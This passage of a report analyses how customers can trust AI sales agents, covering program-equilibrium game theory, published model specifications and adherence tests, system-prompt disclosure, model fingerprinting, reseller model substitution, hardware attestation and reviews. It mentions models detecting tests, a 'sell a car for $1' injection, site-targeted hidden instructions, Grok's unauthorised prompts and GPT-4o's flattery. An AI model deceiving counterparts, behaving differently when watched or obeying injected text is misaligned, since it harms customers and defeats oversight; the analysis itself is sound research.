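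They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and nobody randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game, in which there is no observation. Suppose two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one player swaps its program for a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates. The player who swapped gets 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

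Information about an agent, however plentiful, therefore helps a customer only if it is tied to the agent's conduct. Knowing an agent's developer, price and writing style doesn't help if an agent that cheats could match them all. In the customer's game, only the agent needs to be able to change its conduct unseen. Duclaux and colleagues show that a player who can deviate undetected must, in equilibrium, be choosing the action with the highest payoff given the other side's action. Such an agent would cheat any customer who dealt with it, so customers walk away and each side gets 1.

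In a black-box test, a counterpart sees how an agent responds to certain inputs but not how it works inside. The agent can behave differently on every other input without changing anything the counterpart has observed, so Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell a real interaction from a test. A customer who always places a $5 order before a $500 one learns only how the agent handles $5 orders. Duclaux and colleagues add that AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them raise the same concern.

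### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs behave against one another in a prisoner's dilemma, to see which would spread. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always |
| **DefectBot** | Never |
| **TitForTatBot** | If the other program cooperates with CooperateBot |
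| **OBot** | If the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **DBot** | If the other program defects against DefectBot |
| **EBot** | If the other program defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated version of itself |
| **DupocBot** | If it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it |
| **CupodBot** | Unless it can prove that the other program will defect against it |

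When programs can read each other's code in full, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, everybody cooperates and gets 2. In the second, everybody defects and gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. In that equilibrium, both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 encounters, and they average 1.5.

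DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player always uses it with a probability of at least one ninth. It keeps exploiters from spreading. If two thirds of a population are CooperateBot and one third are DupocBot, a newcomer running DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, so it averages 2, which is no more than the cooperators get. If DupocBot's share of this mixture were any smaller, DefectBot would do better than the cooperators and spread.

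Duclaux and colleagues then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot, so enough programs resisted exploitation to protect those that were open to it.

The choice of programs affects this result a little. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. That troll helps DefectBot and hurts DupocBot, which left some populations stuck near full defection. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the assumption about that problem was reversed, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full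 cooperation.

In the last set of simulations, each program received only a blurred signal of which program it faced, in the form of probabilities that favoured programs similar to the real one. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how high a probability they required that the other was a program they would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became possible:

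| Probability required | Signal based on similar behaviour | Signal based on similar code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. When the required probability was 0.8 and signals were based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. Under the opposite assumption about proof lengths, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

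Caution hinders cooperation in these simulations, whereas in the customer's game it helped fair agents if customers refused to deal with any agent whose type they hadn't seen. Customers who saw an agent's type were certain of it. In the simulations, everyone has some information but nobody is certain until transparency is complete, so programs that require certainty never cooperate before then, even with each other. The signals also depend on the program that actually runs, so a defecting program cannot acquire a cooperator's signal the way an exploiting agent can buy a label. If it could, populations would need more transparency than they do here to reach cooperation.

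## What do published specifications tell a counterpart?

A model specification is a document in which a developer states how it wants its models to behave. It is the easiest source of information about an agent for a counterpart to consult, since anyone can read it and it covers most or all agents that run on the developer's models. But a developer whose model is dishonest can just as easily publish a specification that says the model is honest.

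Few developers publish a specification. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal for the research organisation GovAI, Chan counts only two that do, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind once wrote rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan finds it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. By that count, a counterpart dealing with an agent built on any other company's model has no specification to read.

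OpenAI revises its Model Spec every few months. The *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The last two deal mostly with teenage users, questions that rest on false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. OpenAI lists no change in either update to how a model should treat the other side of a deal.

### Whom the agent works for

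A customer who chats with a shop's agent is its counterpart, but is also what both companies call a user, and the companies want their models to help users as well as operators. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's specification by Askell and Carlsmith, calls users and operators "principals". It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests Claude should take into account but for whom it does not act. A person who negotiates against a Claude agent is normally a third party, and so has a weaker claim on the agent than the shop's customer does.

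OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its other instructions, then the operator's, then the user's. Text that reaches the model through a tool, such as a web page or an email, has no authority, and the model should treat any instruction in it as information. How an agent should treat a rival negotiator's offer therefore depends on how the operator has built the system. The agent has no duty to do what the rival asks if the offer arrives through a tool, but if the operator passes it on as a user message, the agent should comply unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts. The rival usually can't tell which way its offer reaches the agent.

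### Honesty that an operator can switch off

By default, OpenAI's models must not mislead users, operators or third parties. The rule covers both false statements and deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. A shop's agent that knew a bicycle had a cracked frame and kept quiet about it would break the rule.

But an operator can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know, so it instructs the bot to deflect or say it doesn't know. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers it, OpenAI marks as correct the reply that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that operators who use its models to mislead people may be violating its separate usage policies, but that the model should still comply.

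An operator who wants an agent to lie must say so explicitly in its written instructions, because telling it to sell as much as possible does not give it permission to lie. This doesn't help a customer at the time of the deal, but it leaves evidence for anyone who later sees the instructions.

Operators cannot override some rules. A model should refuse to help with illegal activity or reveal people's private information, whoever asks. In principle, this rules out plain fraud. But most commercial conduct falls between fraud and generosity, and there the operator decides. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions, and specifically not to enforce morality. If an operator asks for the highest price a customer will pay, a model that follows the Model Spec has no independent reason to settle for less.

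OpenAI justifies giving operators this freedom by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. As in the customer's game, this works only if customers can tell which agents to avoid, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about an operator's instructions and may have different goals from the operator. OpenAI makes a firmer promise for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where customisation will never override anything in the Model Spec above the lowest level, which mainly covers matters like style. The honesty rule ranks above that level. OpenAI encourages other businesses that use the models to make the same promise but does not require it.

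The Model Spec is also meant to make agents hard to trick. A car dealer's bot should refuse when a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. An agent should not grant free shipping because a customer hid a demand for it in a form about communication preferences. An agent should also consider whether an outside party is trustworthy before sending it private information. These rules protect the principal from manipulation, but they don't make an agent exploitation-resistant in the sense used in the evolutionary models, where such an agent cooperates with those who cooperate and withdraws from those who cheat. The car bot, for example, refuses to sell for $1 whether or not the customer is honest.

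### Honesty toward everyone

Anthropic sets a stricter standard. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and this includes white lies. They want the rule against lying to work almost like one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, though it is not one. They also rank ethical conduct above helpfulness to operators, so Claude should normally refuse an operator's instruction to lie to a customer. An agent that followed this standard probably could not give Fred's answer, but it could decline to discuss the subject.

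That freedom to stay silent matters in bargaining. If Claude is selling a bicycle for someone who would accept $40, it may keep that figure to itself, but it may not invent another buyer who has offered $60. But if a buyer asks whether the seller would take $40, and the agent says "no" whenever that is true and stays silent otherwise, the buyer can infer "yes" from its silence. To keep the figure private, an honest agent has to refuse all such questions, including those it could answer to its advantage. OpenAI recommends the same policy for confidential instructions. A model asked whether its instructions contain a certain word should refuse to answer whether or not they do.

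Claude's honesty doesn't depend on the other side being honest. In this respect the constitution describes a generous agent, one that gives counterparts more than self-interest requires, whatever they do in return. But this generosity is limited to telling the truth. Claude still bargains for the seller, and the honesty standard doesn't oblige it to offer a good price. This makes it a fair agent for a customer who can be cheated only by a lie, but not for one who overpays without being lied to.

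Claude's obligations to third parties, beyond honesty, are harder to predict. Anthropic mostly prefers training judgement to setting fixed rules, though Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that firm commitments can make a model harder to manipulate. A counterpart would benefit from all three. It can plan around "Claude does not lie", but it cannot work out from "Claude gives weight to your interests" how much that weight is worth in dollars.

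The constitution also has gaps. It applies to Anthropic's mainline models, and the company says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Anthropic trains Claude on more specific guidelines too, some of which it may not publish widely, although it wants them all to be consistent with the constitution.

### Do models behave as the documents describe?

Neither company says that its models always behave as its specification describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what current models do. Training can lag behind a revision or produce the wrong behaviour by accident. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. A counterpart who reads a rule in the Model Spec therefore can't tell from the text whether it describes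 how the current agent behaves or how OpenAI hopes a future one will.

In a well-known accident in April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more flattering toward users, contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec. The company blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training.

In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of how closely its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. In one, the operator has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes only one. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation and its note. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

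| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 72% |
| **OpenAI o3** | 80% |
| **GPT-5 Instant** | 82% |
| **GPT-5 Thinking** | 89% |
| **GPT-5.3 Instant** | 84% |
| **GPT-5.4 Thinking** | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. Part of the improvement appears only because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. The figures also date quickly, since OpenAI had introduced a newer flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, by July.

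A bigger problem for a counterpart is that the test leaves out agentic settings, where a model takes actions such as placing orders, and uses simple everyday requests instead of attempts to trick the model. OpenAI says it measures agentic behaviour internally with other tests. With only two or three conversations per clause, the published test also provides little evidence about whether a model follows any single rule, such as the one against misleading third parties. A model could fail over something irrelevant to a trade, such as writing three haikus, and still be safe to buy from. It could also pass nearly everything and misbehave only when money is involved.

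In *SpecEval*, an earlier audit from outside the companies, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when judged by another copy of itself. They used GPT-4.1 to write twenty test prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2023 Anthropic constitution and Google's Sparrow rules, then put all 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. By this standard, Anthropic's models complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

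A model may judge its own kind too leniently, but the scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of models from all three companies. The choice of prompts matters more, because they deliberately picked a mixture that would draw out both good and bad replies. A score of 76 per cent therefore does not mean that a quarter of ordinary replies break the rules.

Some failures also reflected flaws in the specification itself. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for generic safety advice with a disclaimer, so judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which a bystander would presumably want to know. The audit is also dated, since Anthropic has replaced the 2023 text with a very different constitution and the newest Claude model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

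Both sets of results suggest that models follow their specifications most of the time in conversation. That may be reliable enough for a customer but still cause a problem for the market. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent honours 87 per cent of its deals and cheats on the rest. In the customer's game, its customers average 2.61, more than the 1 they get by walking away, so they keep dealing. The agent averages 3.26, while an agent that is always fair earns 3. If customers can't tell the two apart, the less reliable agent spreads. An even less reliable agent would earn more, until customers were getting a fair deal only a third of the time and had no reason to stay.

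Operators may keep the lapses that make them money. An operator that compares sales under several versions of a prompt could select for such lapses without noticing. Random lapses are less worrying, because a model that lapses at random will sometimes cheat its own principal.

### Publishing the evidence

Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow their specifications. Before release, they would publish test results for each behaviour in the specification or explain why there are none. After release, they would publish results from real use and list serious violations and how they responded. They would also describe their internal procedures, including whether a particular employee is responsible for adherence.

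He points to specific gaps. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, covers how to stop it from destroying data but includes no clear test of whether it pauses for approval when the Model Spec requires it to. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to post frequent antisemitic comments. The risk framework that xAI published the following month described no measures against such changes.

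Chan expects developers to gain commercially from reporting, because buyers in fields like health care and government want evidence before they commit. If so, companies might compete to be trustworthy. This is plausible for large buyers with staff to read the reports, but much less so for an individual customer returning a purchase.

He acknowledges several problems. Developers who have to show that they follow their specifications may write vaguer ones, or leave out whatever is hard to achieve. Readers may not know what 95 per cent adherence means, or whether 98 per cent is meaningfully better. A low score might reflect a difficult goal instead of a lack of effort. No developer would publish an objectionable aim, such as a hidden loyalty to the company that made the model, so a model could follow every line of its specification and still have such an aim.

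Vague specifications are a particular problem for counterparts. "Never invent a competing offer" is a useful promise because one recorded conversation can prove it false. "Treat all parties with appropriate consideration" would score higher but tell a counterpart almost nothing.

Chan also raises the possibility that operators should publish their own specifications. He thinks these might be more useful than the developers' documents, because operators know their field and have a stronger reason to spell out how an agent should behave in it. This is probably the proposal's most valuable idea for customers, because operators' specifications could cover conduct that developers leave to them. A shop could state, for example, that its agent will disclose known defects or will never falsely claim that stock is running out.

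### What a false specification costs

In the customer's game, a label keeps out agents that exploit customers only if it lowers their payoff by at least 2 more per encounter than it lowers the payoff of fair agents. Publishing a specification lowers both payoffs equally, so the difference has to come from penalties for lies that are caught. If one cheated customer in a hundred can prove the cheating, the penalty has to be at least 200 each time, forty times what the agent earned from the deal. Checks that catch more cheating reduce the penalty needed, to 20 if one cheated customer in ten can prove it.

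European rules provide some checking. According to Chan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Developers may also have to document how well their models follow the parts that relate to systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as harmful manipulation. This would probably cover a rule against deceiving people, but not many other rules. Chan gives the example of a model that breaks the law, which is not in itself a listed risk. Overcharging a customer presumably concerns the regulators even less. The documents go to the AI Office, not the public, so a counterpart benefits only if the regulator acts on them.

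A US presidential order requires language models bought by the federal government to be truthful when users ask for facts, and agencies can ask vendors what they have done to achieve this. An agency can write the truthfulness requirement into a contract and refuse to pay if the model falls short. Ordinary customers would have to rely on consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public.

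A deception case based on a specification would not be easy to win. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. These warnings make the documents more accurate, but they also turn a promise about conduct into a statement of intent. One bad conversation doesn't show that such a statement is false. Whoever brought the case would need evidence that the company was training its models toward something else, and that evidence is inside the company.

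The penalty may also fall on the wrong party. When an operator instructs an agent to mislead customers, the operator gets the extra revenue, but the developer may take the blame because its name is on the specification. The developer can penalise the operator by closing its account, which OpenAI says it may do when operators break its usage policies. A developer's willingness to do this may matter as much to the customer as anything in the specification.

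Developers have one strong reason of their own to keep their word. Askell and Carlsmith observe that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a single convenient lie can damage trust in all its later conversations. A shop that expects never to see a customer again lacks this reason, so a developer's promise is more believable than the same promise from a small operator, although it usually covers less of what the customer wants to know.

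### How much a counterpart can learn

A developer's specification gives a p of roughly zero for anything an operator can change. A shop that treats customers well and one that exploits them can run the same model under the same specification, so a customer can't learn from reading it which kind of shop they are dealing with. This applies to prices, refunds and sales pressure. It also applies to some lies in products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

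Direct lies by a Claude agent are a better case, because Anthropic's rule against them distinguishes it from agents whose developers promise nothing. To use this, a customer has to know both which model they are dealing with and what its developer has promised. If, as a guess, three customers in ten know the first and one in five of those knows the second, p is 0.06. Fair agents need p to reach 1/2 to take over the customer's game, which would require both proportions to be around 70 per cent. At 0.06, fair agents remain at a third of the market and only about 6 per cent of uninformed customers are willing to deal.

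A specification can also help customers in a way p doesn't measure. If developers train most of the models in a market to be honest, customers can deal with strangers and usually come out ahead. With 90 per cent of agents fair, a customer who deals with everyone averages 2.7. But agents that exploit customers also gain from that trust, so any operator willing to cheat has a reason to switch to a model that will.

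Few shoppers will read a constitution the length of a short book before buying a bicycle, but a counterpart that is itself an AI agent can read one in seconds and apply it to every negotiation. For direct lies, p could then approach the probability that the agent correctly identifies the model it is negotiating with.

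## Can a counterpart see which model it faces and what instructions it was given?

Suppose two bicycle shops run their customer service on the same Claude model. The first shop's system prompt tells the agent to insist on the list price and refuse any return the law doesn't require. The second shop's tells it to refund any bicycle within 90 days without argument. Neither agent has to lie, so both can comply with Anthropic's constitution. A customer who finds a $400 bicycle uncomfortable after three weeks gets $400 back from the second shop and nothing from the first.

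OpenAI says its specification describes "the model, not the entire product", so a counterpart has to find out both which model it faces and what the operator has told it to do. Identifying the model is becoming easy, at least for a counterpart that is itself an AI agent, but finding out the operator's instructions is still hard.

### Who publishes system prompts

Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reported that Anthropic promised in August 2024 to publish the default system prompts of its Claude apps and log any changes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, which some chats use when web search is off, and doesn't publish the versions that other chats use. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the interface through which businesses build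 their own agents, so a bicycle shop's customers can't learn anything from them about the shop's instructions.

Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these prompts, found a gap in them even for the apps they cover. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 when it would end an abusive conversation. The model gave detailed rules that are missing from the published prompt, and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the app adds for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison had already noted that Anthropic leaves the descriptions of Claude's tools out of the published prompts.

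The published history is still useful. Willison compared two versions and saw that Anthropic had added a long rule against reproducing song lyrics within days of news that music publishers were suing it. A similar history for a shop would show customers when the shop tightened its refund policy.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that other developers disclosed less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so whoever hosts a model chooses its prompt, but neither company disclosed the prompt for its own hosted service. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May.

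All of these are developers' own products. An ordinary operator has a good reason not to publish its whole prompt, which may contain the lowest price it will accept. Publishing that would hurt a fair seller as much as an exploiting one. A shop could publish its refund instructions and keep its lowest price secret, but customers would have to trust that it had left out nothing else that mattered.

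### What an agent may keep to itself

A customer can also ask the agent. Claude's constitution lets an operator give Claude another name and have it decline to reveal its system prompt or which company's model it runs on. But Claude should not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. OpenAI's Model Spec lets an operator have the agent give a false answer, as Fred does about GPT-4.

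When a shop's agent refuses to answer, customers learn little about whether the shop is fair or exploiting, because fair shops also have prices and supplier terms to protect. If only exploiting shops told their agents to stay silent, customers could avoid every agent that refused to answer.

The answers are also easy to manipulate. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt that called them Llama, Meta's model. The models generally said they were Llama, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. Without such a prompt, they named their family and developer but answered questions about their exact size or version correctly less than 5 per cent of the time.

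### The line missing from Grok's published prompt

xAI changed Grok's system prompt several times in 2025 in ways that test how far a counterpart can rely on publication. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In a post that Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces, Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

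On 14 May someone made another unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

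xAI later blamed Grok's antisemitic comments in July on a line in the prompt telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found no such line in the history of the prompts published on GitHub, so a user who checked there that week would not have seen it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompt in use without anyone noticing.

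This may have been carelessness, but it still misled any user who relied on the public copy. People looked for a cause because Grok's posts were public and shocking. Probably nobody would look if a shop's real prompt differed from its published one by a single line about refunds.

### What an Agent Card leaves out

Agents that deal directly with each other can introduce themselves through Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent offers an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, provider, web address, skills and login requirements. The provider can sign the card digitally so that others can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since.

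The standard card has no field for the underlying model, the system prompt or the principal's aims. A provider can write "we never mislead buyers" in the description, but exploitative agents can easily copy that promise, and the signature proves only who made it.

### Recognising a model by its habits

An agent that won't name its model still leaves clues in its writing. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech, and found that models have writing habits much as human authors do. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, applied this approach to ordinary chats about customer service and negotiation. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well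 such habits survive rewriting.

The newest models can tell which model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed them a story or article and asked which model wrote it. Websites can instead watch how an agent behaves. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the models behind browsing agents from what they do on a page.

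*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) introduces a multiple-choice quiz that a website can present to a visiting agent as a security check. The questions have no right answer. When asked to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe 20 times out of 20, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times.

| Source | Evidence | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **McGovern and colleagues** | One text of 300–500 words | Two models and humans | F1 of 0.91–0.94 |
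| **White and colleagues** | A few turns of chat | 6 models | 98% correct |
| **Modarres and colleagues** | One answer | 8 models | 81% correct, or 56% after a full rewrite with formatting removed |
| **Desai and colleagues** | One story or article | No list given; texts came from 11 developers | Right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at most 35% for the rest |
| ***Known By Their Actions*** | Actions on web pages | 14 models | F1 of 0.73–0.79 |
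| **Yan and colleagues** | Ten quiz answers | 25 models | 99% correct |

F1 is a score out of 1 that falls when a classifier misses a model's texts or attributes texts by others to that model.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 61 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. This matters little to a counterpart that wants to know which specification applies, because a developer usually writes one specification for its main models.

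A model from another developer that writes like Claude is a bigger problem. Desai and colleagues found that the identifying models usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. They suggest that distillation, training one model on another's output, may explain such mix-ups.

Suppose customers in a market deal only with agents they recognise as Claude, because of Anthropic's rule against lying. Fair agents run on Claude and customers recognise them 98 per cent of the time, so they average 2.96 in the customer's game. Exploiting agents run on a lookalike that customers mistake for Claude with probability f, so they average 1 + 4f, which is more than fair agents earn once f exceeds 0.49. "Usually" means more than half the time, so exploiting agents could profit from the resemblance without having to disguise themselves. Bargaining messages may be easier or harder to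 identify than stories. The quiz might also tell the lookalikes apart, since with 21 questions Yan and colleagues identified each of their 25 models at least 99 per cent of the time.

But Yan and colleagues present their quiz as a method of attack. A shopping site that can identify the visiting model could show it fake promotions, or hidden instructions that work on that model, while human visitors see the normal page. Being recognisable can therefore make an agent easier to exploit, like a player who is known to always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

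Knowing which model they face does not necessarily help agents cooperate. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told agents in cooperative games which model family each of the others belonged to. The groups split by model family, although the task did not reward this, and used 55 per cent more tokens on average to reach a decision.

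### Traces of the instructions

An agent's instructions are harder to identify than its model. When White and colleagues tried to tell which of two known system prompts an agent was using, they were right 91 per cent of the time on average, but less than 80 per cent of the time when one prompt paraphrased the other. They also needed about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which a customer does not have for a shop's secret prompt.

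Their other method judges only whether two conversations came from the same agent, and it works on new prompts. They measure it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen matching pair above a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. On five airlines' real chatbots, with names and flight details disguised, it reached 0.93. But from a single pair, the method recognised only 37 per cent of matches at a false-alarm rate just under 10 per cent, compared with 76 per cent from 50 pairs at a slightly lower rate.

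A purchasing agent that serves thousands of customers could collect 50 conversations with a shop in a day and notice that the shop had changed its AI's instructions, but it wouldn't know whether the new instructions were better or worse for customers.

### When the supplier swaps the model

An operator may itself be wrong about which model its agent uses. Most operators rent a model through an API, and a supplier can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't sell it. Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test for the advertised model and another three differed substantially from it. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official API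 and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

A failed fingerprint test is a strong reason to suspect fraud but doesn't prove it. These resellers are also probably much worse than official channels. Still, the figures show that an operator can name a model in good faith and mislead its customers.

Suppliers that substitute another model for only some answers are harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The audit first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, such as how much randomness the supplier allows, and then counts the answers that remain too surprising.

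The audit used 200 requests, for which the supplier charged less than $0.16. When a supplier replaced 10 per cent of answers with those of a substitute model, the audit caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In one test, though, it never caught the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model. The audit also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

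Cai and colleagues found other ways for a supplier to avoid detection. Their text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling original models from quantised versions, which store numbers less precisely to save money. A supplier can also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Proof from the hardware

A more direct solution is hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip vouches for the software it is running. Chan suggests that developers use it to let outsiders verify that the system prompt in use matches the published one. For a shop's agent, it could work like this:

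1. The host loads the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter.
2. The chip computes a hash of what it has loaded. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The counterpart sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. The random number stops the host from reusing an old signature.
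4. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the published model and prompt. It also checks that its connection ends inside the protected area, since otherwise the shop could display one agent and run another.

This would have exposed the mismatch in Grok's prompt in July 2025 if the chip's measurement had included the prompt. A shop could keep its prompt private by showing it to an auditor, who would publish the hash with a statement that the prompt contains no instruction to mislead customers.

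Attestation would not prove that the agent behaves well. A model can disregard a prompt that tells it to be fair. The shop can give the agent new instructions during a conversation, unless the attested software prevents it. It can also let the agent promise refunds that the shop's payments department then refuses. The counterpart also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced total output by 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first token by 16 per cent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by 15 per cent. They see adoption as the main obstacle, because hosts need suitable hardware and software that others can inspect.

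Companies already use attestation to protect privacy. Since 2024, Apple's Private Cloud Compute has let iPhones check that a server runs publicly listed software before they send it a request. But Chan describes attestation of system prompts as a future plan that developers could announce. A shop could seldom prove its good intentions this way without help from the developer or cloud company that rents it the model, because that company controls the chips.

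## Can reviews and reputation reveal how an agent treats counterparts?

A customer who cannot see a shop's instructions to its agent can still ask earlier customers how the agent treated them. Their reviews have an advantage over a published prompt because they describe what the agent did, and an agent may not follow its prompt.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose half the agents in a market are fair and never cheat, and the other half are exploiting agents that cheat in 5 per cent of their dealings. A customer looks up an agent and finds 50 past dealings without a complaint. A fair agent always has a record like that. An exploiting agent has one with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how likely it makes the evidence, so the chance that the agent is fair is

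0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.077) ≈ 0.93

Ten clean dealings would bring it to only 63 per cent, and 100 would bring it to more than 99 per cent.

In practice, fair agents get complaints too, for example when a courier is late. If fair agents get a complaint in 1 per cent of dealings and exploiting agents in 6 per cent, 50 clean dealings still bring the chance that an agent is fair to 93 per cent. A single complaint multiplies the odds that the agent is exploiting by six, and it takes about 35 more clean dealings to cancel that out.

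A record is much less informative when the victims don't notice the cheating or when it happens only in unusual conditions:

| What an exploiting agent does | Chance that an agent is fair after 50 clean dealings |
|---|---|
| **Cheats in 5% of dealings, and every victim complains** | 93% |
| **Cheats in 5% of dealings, and one victim in ten complains** | 56% |
| **Cheats only on the one order in 1,000 that exceeds $500** | 51% |

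In the last case, it would take about 2,560 clean dealings to reach 93 per cent. A customer who is about to spend $500 should therefore look for reviews of large orders and ignore those of small ones. Even if an unfair agent would cheat on only half of its large orders, five clean large orders raise the chance that the agent is fair to 97 per cent. An average star rating hides this information because it mixes orders of all sizes.

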